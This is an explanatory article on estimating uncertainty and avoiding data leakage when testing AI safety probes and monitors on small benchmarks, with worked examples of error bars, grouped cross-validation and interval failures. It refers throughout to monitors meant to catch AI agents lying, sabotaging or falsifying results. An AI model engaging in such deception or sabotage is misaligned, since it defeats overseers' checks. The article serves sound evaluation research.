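# Honest uncertainty estimates for small benchmarks in AI safety research

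## What a probe or monitor result measures, and what its error bar claims

AI safety researchers build tools that detect unwanted behaviour by language models, such as lying, sabotage or helping with a cyberattack. To measure how well a tool works, they run it on examples whose correct labels they already know and count how often it gets them right. Writing and labelling good examples takes expert time, so many of these datasets hold only a few hundred questions or dialogues. The result is an estimate. A different few hundred examples would have given a somewhat different one, and an error bar is meant to show how different. Researchers compute error bars in several ways, so two bars that look identical on a chart can rest on different assumptions about what would change if someone repeated the study.

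### How a probe works

A *monitor* is any system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or activations to flag unwanted behaviour. *Activations* are the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Some monitors are language models prompted to judge a conversation. Others are *probes*, which are small classifiers, usually linear, trained on activations. Probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and the findings informed Google's deployment of probes in its public Gemini models.

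To train a probe, a researcher runs each labelled text through the model once and saves the activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers (a vector) for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The researcher then has to get from many vectors to one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, averages over all the tokens of the model's response except the last five. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), on content filters, takes the vector at a single token. A standard method called logistic regression then finds one weight for each activation value, plus a constant b, so that the score

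score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

comes out high for examples with a positive label (lies, say) and low for the rest. Even simpler recipes can work. In one of those that Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tried, the weights are just the average activations of 100 harmful prompts minus the average activations of 100 harmless ones, rescaled to a standard length.

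A probe usually has more weights than training examples. With 4,096 weights, it can perfectly fit even random labels on a few hundred examples. Its accuracy on its training data is therefore worthless as evidence, so researchers have to test it on examples it wasn't trained on.

### From scores to results

An invented truthfulness benchmark has 120 questions, each with two true and two false answer options. Each pairing of a question with one of its options is a *row*, so there are 480 rows, and the four rows from one question form a *question group*. A linear probe uses 4,096 activation values to label each row as true or false. For now, assume the probe is *frozen*, meaning its developers fixed its weights before testing it on these questions. It labels 408 of the 480 rows correctly.

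Its *accuracy* is then 408/480, or 85%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but users of a monitor rarely want that. The *detection rate* is the share of positive rows that the monitor flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of negative rows that it flags (also called the true- and false-positive rates). Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a row. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also sets off more false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, since nearly all traffic is harmless.

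*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive row scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

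A monitor with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate, because in deployment it may be allowed only a handful of false alarms per thousand inputs. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the positive cases with its threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate, and 18.9% with it set for 1%. Llorente-Saguer found the same pattern in a deployed safety classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.94 and detected 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. It therefore helps to check whether a result is an AUROC or a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate before asking how precise it is.

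### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The *standard error* of a result is the standard deviation that the result would show if someone repeated the study many times. For an accuracy p measured on n independent rows, the formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In the invented benchmark, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/480) = 0.0163, or 1.6 percentage points. It is easy to confuse with the standard deviation of the data. Each row counts as 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong), and the standard deviation of these values is 0.357. The standard deviation measures how much rows differ from each other, and it stays about the same as rows are added. Dividing it by √480 gives the standard error, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

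A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 85% ± 3.2 points, or 81.8% to 88.2%.

Whether a method lives up to its 95% is a matter of fact. *Coverage* is how often its intervals do contain the true value, and it falls when the assumptions behind the formula fail. Suppose that on every question the invented probe gets either all four rows right or all four wrong. The 480 rows then carry no more information than 120 would, and the true standard error is 3.3 points, twice the computed one. An interval of ± 3.2 points would contain the true value only about 67% of the time, even though its label reads 95%. (A clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within question groups, repairs this.)

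Many charts of AI results show one standard error on each side of the estimate, and many don't label it as such. With a large sample, that range is a 68% interval. For the invented benchmark, it would run from 83.4% to 86.6%, and a reader who took it for a 95% interval would think the result twice as precise as it is. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* points out that with three observations, the same range is only a 58% interval. This applies when a researcher trains a probe with three random seeds and plots the mean plus or minus one standard error.

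Experts misread these bars too. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals adjusted a figure until two means looked just significantly different to them. Many did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo looked at how AI companies label their error bars. The bars on one leaderboard were labelled only as a "range", and the only report he came across that used 95% intervals as error bars was from the evaluator METR.

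Advice differs a little on which error bars to report. Arawjo recommends 95% intervals by default, as does *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers. A conference checklist for authors, reproduced in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), allows bars of one standard error if the paper identifies them. Reporting one standard error is harmless in a table, since a reader can multiply it by 1.96, but the 95% interval seems clearly better on a chart, where people compare bars by eye.

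### Deciding what the result is about

The formula for the standard error doesn't specify what counts as repeating the study. It could mean writing new questions, training a new probe, or running the same files again. Which one applies depends on what the 85% is meant to measure, so a researcher has to decide that before choosing an error bar.

A company about to install a particular probe wants to know how well that probe, with its existing weights, will do on new questions of the same kind. The error bar has to account for the random choice of test questions, but not for the choice of training set, because nobody is going to retrain the probe.

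Research papers usually claim something broader, for instance that linear probes on a middle layer can detect falsehoods. This is a claim about a *training procedure*, which produces a probe from a dataset. Another team using the same procedure would collect different training examples and get a probe with different weights, which might perform better or worse. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) defines R(h, D) as the average error of one trained predictor h on new data from a distribution D. The performance of the procedure is the average of R(h, D) over all the training sets of a given size that could be drawn from D, and over the random choices made in training. An error bar for this average has to cover variation in the training data as well as in the test questions. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part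 of a dataset and tests on another, comes closer to estimating this average than to estimating the performance of any one probe.

Sometimes only the exact questions in the benchmark matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving theory test with public questions and a list of important open problems. In that case, a frozen probe on fixed texts has no sampling uncertainty, because anyone who reruns it on the 480 rows will get 408 right.

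Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into a statistical model in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares the two for a set of language models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. Intervals from the usual formula, the standard deviation divided by √n, were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which means the data could show that one model did better on this test but not that it is better at similar questions.

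For safety claims the exact-questions reading is almost never the right one. Nobody will deploy a lie detector against the same 120 questions.

### What varies, and which error bars cover it

At least five things in a study of a probe or monitor could have turned out differently. Someone wrote the *questions* and could have written others. The probe learned from one of many possible *training samples*. A *random seed* set the probe's starting weights and the order in which it processed the data. If the dataset contains text written by a language model, those *sampled answers* were partly random and would be different if sampled again. People or other models assigned the *labels*, some of which are wrong or debatable. For tests of AI agents, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists randomness in the hardware, the agent's environment and the evaluation procedure.

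No common error bar covers all five.

| Error bar | What it lets vary | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial bar, √(p(1 − p)/n) | Test rows, as if all were independent, including chance variation in sampled answers and labels | Training sample, seed |
| Standard deviation across folds | Test questions, and the training sample in part | Seed, unless each fold gets a new one |
| Spread over seeds | Starting weights and data order | Questions, training sample, sampled answers, labels |
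| Bootstrap over rows | The same as the binomial bar | Training sample and seed, unless the researcher retrains the probe on every resample |

In *k-fold cross-validation* the researcher splits the data into k parts (folds) and tests on each part a probe trained on the others. With ten folds, the invented benchmark would have 12 questions, or 48 rows, in each. If rows were independent, the accuracies of the ten folds would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, as expected for tests of 48 rows. Dividing by √10 gives 1.6 points, the same as the binomial bar, so "85 ± 5.2" and "85 ± 1.6" can both be honest summaries of the same data if the paper labels them. Neither fully captures the effect of the training sample, because any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their data.

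The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by recomputing a result on many datasets resampled from the original. The estimate covers only variation in whatever the researcher resamples. Llorente-Saguer's 95% intervals come from 1,000 resamples of the evaluation prompts, with the directions already fitted, so they do not show how the results would vary with a different 200 training prompts. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic chart label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and complains that it does not identify the quantity shown. The label most naturally means that the procedure resamples answers and keeps the problems fixed. If so, the error bars do not include any uncertainty from the choice of problems.

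Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of variation matters on five machine-learning tasks, including image recognition and text classification. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others constant. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the search for good training settings caused about as much as the starting weights. On the three classification tasks, the simple binomial formula came close to predicting the spread from resampled data, which suggests that the limited size of the test set was the main cause of that spread.

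These were neural networks, and the seed should matter even less for a simple probe. *Unread or Unenforced?* notes that its logistic regression is deterministic once the seed is set. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs with 100 seeds. A basic linear probe had a test loss (a weighted error rate) of 0.064 with the median seed and 0.061 with the best. One of their more complicated designs had losses of 0.076 and 0.022. A linear probe's results can therefore vary very little across seeds, regardless of how much data they are based on.

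Wang gives an example of what such a spread leaves out. On 100 true-or-false questions, one model answers 50 correctly and another answers 52. Each model gives the same answers every time, so rerunning them produces no variation. But if each question has a 50% chance of being one that the model gets right, the number of correct answers on a new set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a two-question lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

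Error bars in the same chart can reflect different sources of variation. In one chart, Kramár and colleagues compare probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and give both 95% intervals. The probe intervals reflect how much the result would change if the team trained another 100 seeds and picked the best. The language model ran once with its randomness switched off, so its intervals reflect the finite test set. The team explains this clearly in an appendix, adding that the probe intervals are typically wider because choosing among seeds adds more variance than the test set does at the sizes used. But the probes were tested on the same finite test set, and their intervals omit that variation. Comparing the methods on equal terms would require including it.

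Readers need to know which factors of variability an error bar captures, such as the train/test split or the initialization, and how it was calculated. Under the author checklist, authors should report both.

### Questions as a sample from a larger population

A claim about new questions requires an assumption about where those questions come from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) takes the usual approach, which treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary, calls this population the "question universe". The benchmark score is an estimate of the average score over the whole universe, which is the quantity of interest.

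Miller then splits the score on question i into two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the average score that the model would get on that question if it answered again and again, and εᵢ is the luck of one particular answer, which averages out to zero. With n independently drawn questions, the variance of the benchmark score (the square of its standard error) is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where σ² is the variance of ε on a given question. Var(x) is the *between-question* part. It is large when some questions are much harder than others. E[σ²] is the *within-question* part, and it is large when the model gives inconsistent answers to the same question. More questions reduce both. Asking the same questions again reduces only the within-question part: with K answers per question, averaged into one score, it becomes E[σ²]/K.

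In Miller's example, each answer is either right or wrong, and the chance x of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The between-question variance is then 1/12, and the within-question variance is the average of x(1 − x), which is 1/6. With one answer per question, the total is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. With K answers per question, it is 1/12 + 1/(6K), so the benefit of adding answers shrinks quickly as K grows.

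| Answers per question | Variance (before dividing by n) | Reduction | Standard error with 120 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none | 4.6 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 3.7 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3.2 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3.0 points |
| No limit | 1/12 | 2/3 | 2.6 points |

Resampling answers can cut the variance by at most two-thirds here, because the 120 questions stay the same. Using those extra answers on new questions reduces it more. Four answers to each of 120 questions give a standard error of 3.2 points, while single answers to 480 different questions would give 2.3. The exact fractions depend on Miller's assumption about question difficulty. If most questions are either very easy or very hard for the model, most of the variance comes from differences between questions, and repeated answers help less.

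Real benchmarks differ a lot in this respect. According to NIST, a set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on any given question in the table task than in the logic task, but the table questions differed more from each other. Repeated answers would therefore reduce the error bar more on the logic task, which a researcher couldn't tell from the two averages.

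The weak point of the population model is its assumption that questions are drawn at random from a defined universe, which benchmark questions rarely are. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items. Most researchers write questions themselves, reuse old ones or select them by some rule. The interval then applies, at best, to further questions that the same people might have produced in the same way. That population is much narrower than "lies" or "harmful requests", but the interval is still useful, because a monitor that cannot be shown to work on those questions is unlikely to work elsewhere.

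### How often papers report any uncertainty

Few benchmark papers do the statistics that would raise these problems. A review by Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of 445 benchmark articles (about 71) "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Arawjo cites this figure as the share that conducted any statistical tests, but it could also include articles with error bars and no formal test.

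The review covered three machine-learning conferences from 2018 to 2024 and three language-processing conferences from 2020 to 2024. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles by keyword, used a language model to screen the 2,189 matches, and had 29 experts read the remaining articles. When two experts coded the same article, their agreement across all the categorical questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the 16% is approximate. It is also limited evidence about AI safety in particular, because only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review, or anything from 2025 or 2026.

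The 16% also doesn't distinguish suitable error bars from unsuitable ones. Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a worked example. Under statistical methods, they note that the GSM8K paper compared models over multiple runs and reported standard deviations. Those runs all used the same problems, so the standard deviations don't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

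## Splitting the data so that answers to one question stay together

When one small dataset supplies both the training rows and the test rows, many researchers split it by shuffling the rows. This usually puts some answers to a question in the training set and others in the test set. The probe is then tested on questions it has already trained on, so its score may be a poor measure of how well it does on new questions. An error bar doesn't fix this, because it only describes the uncertainty in the score.

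This is a form of *leakage*, where information about the test rows reaches the probe during training or selection. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, and three matter most here: dependence between training and test rows, duplicates on both sides of the split, and preprocessing that uses the test rows. Leakage usually inflates results, as they note, but it can also push a probe's score far below chance.

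### What happens when rows are shuffled

So far, we have assumed that the invented truthfulness probe was frozen before testing. Now suppose that its developers have no other data and use 10-fold cross-validation on the 120 questions. Each row then has an *out-of-fold* score from the one probe that wasn't trained on it, and the 85% is the accuracy across all 480 rows.

There are two ways to make the folds. A *row split* assigns the 480 rows to folds at random. *Grouped cross-validation* assigns the 120 questions to folds, so all four rows of a question are in the same fold.

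Rows from the same question (siblings) have similar activations because they share most of their text. The probe has enough weights to fit all 432 training rows in a row split, partly by using features that identify the question, such as its topic, names and phrasing. A test row shares these features with its siblings in the training set, so its score depends on their labels.

For logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights, the score of a test row x works out as

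score(x) = b + Σ αⱼyⱼ(xⱼ · x),

where the sum runs over the training rows. The label yⱼ is +1 for a true row and −1 for a false one. The weight αⱼ is always positive, and is larger for rows that the probe fits poorly. The product xⱼ · x measures how similar the activations of the two rows are. If the researcher has centred the activations, it is typically near zero for unrelated texts and large for siblings. Each training row therefore pulls similar test rows towards its own label. A sibling with the same label as the test row pulls it the right way, and a sibling with the opposite label pulls it the wrong way.

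In a row split, nearly every test row has such siblings. A test row has none in training only if all three of them land in its own fold. That fold has 47 other places and the dataset has 479 other rows, so the chance is

(47 × 46 × 45)/(479 × 478 × 477) = 0.0009.

The other 99.9% of test rows have at least one sibling in training, and the average test row has 2.7 of its three siblings there. A single split into 80% training and 20% test rows is hardly better, since 99.2% of test rows still have at least one sibling in training.

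A probe that only recognises questions, and can't tell true from false, shows how much this can matter. It gives each test row the label that most of its training siblings have, and guesses if there is a tie. If all four rows of a question shared one label (four rewordings of the same statement, say), this probe would score almost 100%. In the invented benchmark, every row has one sibling with its own label and two with the other, so the majority label is usually wrong and the probe would score about 9%.

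| | Row split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Questions represented in each test fold | about 41 | 12 |
| Test rows with a sibling in training | 99.9% | none |
| Accuracy from recognising questions, four equal labels | nearly 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy from recognising questions, two true and two false | 9% | 50% |

A real probe combines some ability to tell true from false with some recognition of the question, so leakage would shift its score by less. The direction of the shift also depends on which answers to the same question are most alike. If the two true options say the same thing in different words, training on one will push the probe toward the correct label for the other, even though the false options outnumber them. Researchers therefore can't correct a leaky score by subtracting a standard amount and have to split the data again.

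### Scores that are too high

Siblings tend to share a label when the label depends mostly on the question or task. *GRADE* (2026), a study of how to predict whether an AI agent's run will fail, includes 600 runs of a coding agent on only 35 tasks. The agent failed 540 times, and all of its successes came from five tasks, so a model could predict failure largely by recognising the task. The study tested whether features describing how the agent's steps depend on each other improve predictions based on the size of the run alone. These features raised the AUROC by 0.085 when runs were shuffled individually, but lowered it by 0.011, with an interval that included zero, when all runs of a task were kept together. On a second benchmark, where an agent deals with simulated customers, about 60% of the gain remained when runs were kept together by task.

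Splitting rows with opposite labels between training and test sets can also inflate a score if the rows are mirror images. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects this error in an earlier version of the paper. A linear probe has to pick which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, using a language model's activations. The earlier version made two rows from each pair of replies. One was the preferred reply's activations minus the rejected reply's, and the other was the same vector with every sign reversed and the opposite label. Shuffling the rows put many vectors in the training set and their mirror images in the test set.

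This probe had no constant term, so reversing its input reversed its score. Once it had fitted a row correctly, it also got the mirror image right. (In the formula above, the label and the similarity both change sign, so the row still moves the score towards the correct label.) The earlier version reported 84.5% accuracy. After splitting by pair, Kirin got 61.5%. The amount of data also changed, from 1,000 examples to 40,000 pairs, but more training data would normally raise accuracy.

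### Scores below chance

The same paper has a second probe, which classified single replies as preferred or rejected. The two replies in a pair share the whole conversation before them and have opposite labels. The earlier version shuffled the replies independently, so 74% of test replies had their partner in the training set. The probe tended to give each of these replies its partner's label, which was always wrong. Its accuracy was 21.75%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the data was split by pair, its accuracy was 54.9%.

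If the probe was right on 54.9% of the replies that had no partner in training, it must have been right on only about 10% of those that did.

The earlier version cited the low score of a probe given one reply at a time as evidence that the language model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. Kirin has withdrawn that evidence. Reversing the probe's answers and claiming 78% accuracy would not have worked either, because the reversed probe would have been right about 45% of the time on new pairs.

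*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports the same problem in a probe for conflicts between a text and what a language model remembers. The probe was trained on NQ-Swap, a dataset in which each example has one version with a passage containing the correct answer to a question and another with a wrong answer of the same type in its place. The two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels. A probe on layer 8 had an accuracy of 24.4% when the 852 activation vectors were shuffled individually, and 56% when both versions of each example were kept together. A probe on the best layer reached about 88%, so the signal at layer 8 was weak and the leak could easily outweigh it. Scores from a leaky split are therefore also a poor basis for choosing a layer.

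Scores can fall below chance even when no two rows share a question, if a small dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements on each topic. Suppose ten statements are about volcanoes, five of them true, and a random split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. If both test statements are true, the training set has three true statements and five false ones. A probe that picks up on the topic will learn that statements about volcanoes tend to be false, and will get both test statements wrong. If both test statements are false, the probe will learn the opposite and again get both wrong. If the test set has one of each, the training set is balanced and the probe can do no better than guess. Predicting the majority training label for the topic would therefore give an expected accuracy of 28%.

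This happens because the number of true statements in a topic is fixed, so every extra one in training means one fewer in the test set, and the labels on the two sides are anti-correlated. The effect weakens as topics get bigger. With 100 statements on volcanoes and the same 80/20 split, the expected accuracy is about 42%. The effect is worst when a researcher tests one row at a time and trains on all the rest. If half of the 480 rows are true, the training set always has one fewer row with the test row's label than with the opposite label, so a rule that always predicts the more common label scores 0%.

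In the invented benchmark, each question has two true and two false options, so grouping by question keeps true and false options balanced within every topic on both sides of the split, no matter which questions go where. For a dataset of single statements, the researcher can balance the labels within each topic when making the split, or write a separate test set.

A score well below 50% on a balanced dataset is therefore a reason to check the split before looking for an explanation in the model. Leakage that inflates a score is harder to notice, because most researchers hope for a high score.

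### Why leaky results look precise

Leakage often makes accuracy more similar across folds, partly because a row split mixes the questions more evenly. Suppose again that the probe gets all four rows of a question right or all four wrong. With 12 whole questions in each fold, the fold accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points, since one fold may happen to get several hard questions. If the researcher shuffles the same 480 outcomes individually, each fold contains rows from about 41 questions, and the standard deviation falls to about 5 points. The standard error then falls from 3.3 points to 1.6, although no prediction has changed.

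The other reason is that leakage can remove the differences between easy and hard questions. A probe that recognises questions whose rows all share a label will score nearly 100% in every fold. A paper could report that score with a standard deviation of almost zero, although the probe would be guessing on new questions.

Repeating the cross-validation with new shuffles doesn't help. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial aimed mainly at biomedical researchers, explains that repetition only reduces the variation in an estimate of the wrong quantity. In its example, a study with 600 brain recordings from 30 people has only 30 independent units for a claim about new people, however often the researcher reshuffles the recordings. Results that are stable across reshuffles can still mislead. In *GRADE*, the 95% intervals for the AUROCs over five reshuffles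 are no wider than ±0.01, even for the AUROCs behind the gain that disappeared when the runs of each task stayed together. The paper notes that these intervals measure sensitivity to the split and leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### When leakage changes little

Leakage doesn't always affect the results much. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to detect when an earlier step in an arithmetic problem contains a wrong answer. Each of their 500 base problems appears in a clean version and in versions with an error, so ordinary cross-validation puts versions of the same problem in both the training and test sets. They repeated the analysis with all versions of a problem in one fold. On five models (counting one model twice, in two reasoning modes), the AUROC was about 0.99 with both methods, and the difference between them was at most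 0.003.

The strength of the signal probably explains this. If all the training rows with errors differ from the clean ones in the same way, hundreds of rows support the correct label for a test row, and a few other answers to the same question make no difference. When the signal is weak, as at layer 8 in Yen's study, those few answers can determine the result.

Goel and colleagues' 500 problems came from 12 template functions, however, and problems from the same template still appeared on both sides of the split. The result supports a claim about new problems of these types, but doesn't show that the probe would work on a new type.

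How much a leak matters also depends on the detector. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of detecting factual errors on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. One was a small neural network that reads a language model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.730 when all questions about a person were kept together and 0.904 when they weren't. The other detector removes influential keywords from the question and measures how the model's answer changes. Its AUROC rose by only 0.006 when questions about the same person were not kept together. The comparison is imperfect because the grouped scores came from cross-validation and the others from single splits, but this was true for both detectors. The neural network probably gained so much more because activations contain a lot of information about who the question is about.

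Sometimes a leak is real but doesn't explain the suspicious result. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained probes to distinguish two versions of a language model, one trained further on correct answers and one on incorrect answers. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more versions on random data unrelated to honesty, expecting a probe to find little difference between them, but the probe's AUROC was close to 1. Some responses were so short or formulaic that averaging over their tokens gave identical or nearly identical activation vectors, and ordinary cross-validation had put copies in both the training and test sets. A bit-by-bit comparison of the vectors confirmed exact duplicates.

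Zolfaghari then kept each cluster of duplicates in one fold, and the AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1. The extra training had changed the activations in a recognisable way, whatever the data were about. In the main experiment, keeping answers to the same question together lowered the AUROC by at most 0.019.

Grouping is also unnecessary if the claim is only about questions in the training data, though few safety claims are. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for claims about data with the same dependence structure as the test. For instance, if a company's agent runs the same fifty maintenance tasks every night, its monitor will only be used on tasks from its training data, so new runs of those tasks are the right test.

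When every question has only one row, a row split and a grouped split are the same, so similar scores from the two are not evidence that a dataset is free of leakage. The largest gain in *GRADE* came from a dataset with one run per task, so the study describes that gain as untested by the grouping check. Grouping the data takes almost no effort, and it is hard to predict how much a leak will matter, so it makes sense to group by default.

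### How to make a grouped split

The main decision is which rows to keep together. Baygin and colleagues recommend identifying what will be new when someone uses the system, then splitting the data by that unit.

| Dataset | What to keep in one fold |
|---|---|
| Several answer options per question | All options for the question |
| Preferred and rejected replies | Both replies, and any rows computed from them |
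| Several dialogues based on one scenario | All dialogues from the scenario |
| One request in several wordings | All paraphrases of the request |
| Problems generated from templates | All problems from the template, if the claim covers new templates |
| Short or formulaic responses | Every cluster of near-identical texts or activation vectors |

These groups can overlap. If one question is a paraphrase of another, and an answer to the second is a near-duplicate of an answer to a third, all the rows from the three questions belong in one group.

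Using larger groups makes the test more demanding but leaves fewer groups. If the invented benchmark's 120 questions came from only eight templates, grouping by template would leave eight groups, too few for 10-fold cross-validation. *GRADE* had this problem when grouping coding tasks by software project. Only two of the 11 projects had any failed runs, so three of every five test folds contained no failures, and the study couldn't calculate an AUROC. In such cases the researcher can use fewer folds or make a narrower claim, such as one about new questions from the same templates.

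The researcher next assigns whole groups to folds. For the invented benchmark, this means shuffling the 120 question numbers and putting 12 in each fold, so every fold has 24 true and 24 false rows. Where questions differ in their mix of labels, *stratified* grouped cross-validation keeps groups whole and, as far as possible, gives each fold a similar share of positive rows. The Python library scikit-learn offers it as StratifiedGroupKFold. Stratifying matters especially when measuring a leak by comparing a row split with a grouped split. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product for language models, initially used plain grouped folds for this comparison, so the difference in scores reflected both leakage and uneven labels.

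Kirin recommends then checking the split by counting the groups that have rows on both sides. The count has to be zero, and a line of code can stop the analysis if it isn't. Another common check, retraining the probe on randomly shuffled labels, will miss this kind of leak. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset breaks the link between the labels of answers to the same question, so accuracy falls to about 50% even if the split is bad. A better version for the invented benchmark shuffles labels only within each question, so that each question still has two true and two false answers. A leaky split should then give accuracy below 50%, while a grouped split should give about 50%.

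Any step that estimates something from the data must use only the training rows. Before fitting a probe, researchers often rescale each activation value using its mean and standard deviation. Many also reduce thousands of values to a smaller number of combinations, usually with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the combinations that vary most. In 10-fold cross-validation, the researcher should calculate the means, standard deviations and combinations ten times, each time from nine folds, and apply them unchanged to the tenth. The same applies to choosing which activation values to use. With 4,096 values and 480 rows, some values will match the labels by chance, and using the test rows to choose them inflates the score.

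Preprocessing can leak even if it never uses the labels. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026), a study of detecting malicious network traffic, replaced certain technical identifiers with their frequencies. In a deliberate test, the study calculated these frequencies from all the data before making the folds. This raised the F1 score by 0.28, a larger change than any real effect the study went on to measure. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Some identifiers occurred almost only in malicious traffic, so their overall frequency revealed the label. Rescaling activations using all the data will usually do much less harm, but rescaling them correctly is just as easy.

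The same rule applies to choosing settings such as the number of PCA combinations or the strength of the penalty on large weights. If a researcher compares several values on part of the training data, that inner split also has to keep groups together. Otherwise it will favour settings that help the probe recognise questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, another study of how well activations predict a model's answers, Kirin (2026) chose both settings by cross-validation grouped by question, kept the test questions out of that process, and checked in code that no question had answers on both sides of the split.

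## Error bars for accuracy, detection rates and zero-failure results

The simplest case is a frozen probe or monitor tested on fresh, unrelated examples, such as one dialogue from each of many separately written scenarios. Each example is then an independent trial with the same chance of success. Even here, the usual formula gives poor intervals when there are few examples or the probe or monitor is almost always right.

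Suppose researchers run a monitor with a fixed threshold on 420 transcripts of AI agents, each from a different scenario. Twenty contain sabotage and 400 are harmless. The monitor flags 19 of the 20 and 2 of the 400, so its detection rate is 95% and its false-alarm rate is 0.5%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, points out that the sample size for a detection rate is the number of positive examples, not the size of the whole dataset. The 95% estimate therefore comes from only 20 transcripts, and adding more harmless ones would not make it more precise.

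### Where the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval for a rate p observed in n trials is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), known as the Wald interval or the *normal approximation*. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve across repeated studies.

For a detection rate of 19 of 20, the standard error is 4.9 points and the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, although no monitor can detect more than 100% of sabotage. The interval for the false-alarm rate also includes impossible values, running from −0.2% to 1.2% despite the 400 examples. The condition for this, given by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, implies that a 95% interval based on one, two or three errors runs past the end of the scale in any sample of 14 or more.

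The interval has no width when there are no errors. If the monitor flagged all 20 sabotage transcripts, p(1 − p) would be zero and the interval would be 100% to 100%, as if 20 examples had proved the monitor perfect. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics contest with 15.

Cutting the interval off at 100% would hide the first fault, but the interval would still miss the true value too often. Suppose a monitor's true detection rate is 98% and many teams each test it on 100 positive examples. About 13% of the teams will see no misses and get an interval of zero width, and only 87% of all the teams' "95%" intervals will contain 98%. With 20 examples, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found that coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, averaged 85.1% across all possible true rates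 and fell close to zero for rates near 0% or 100%.

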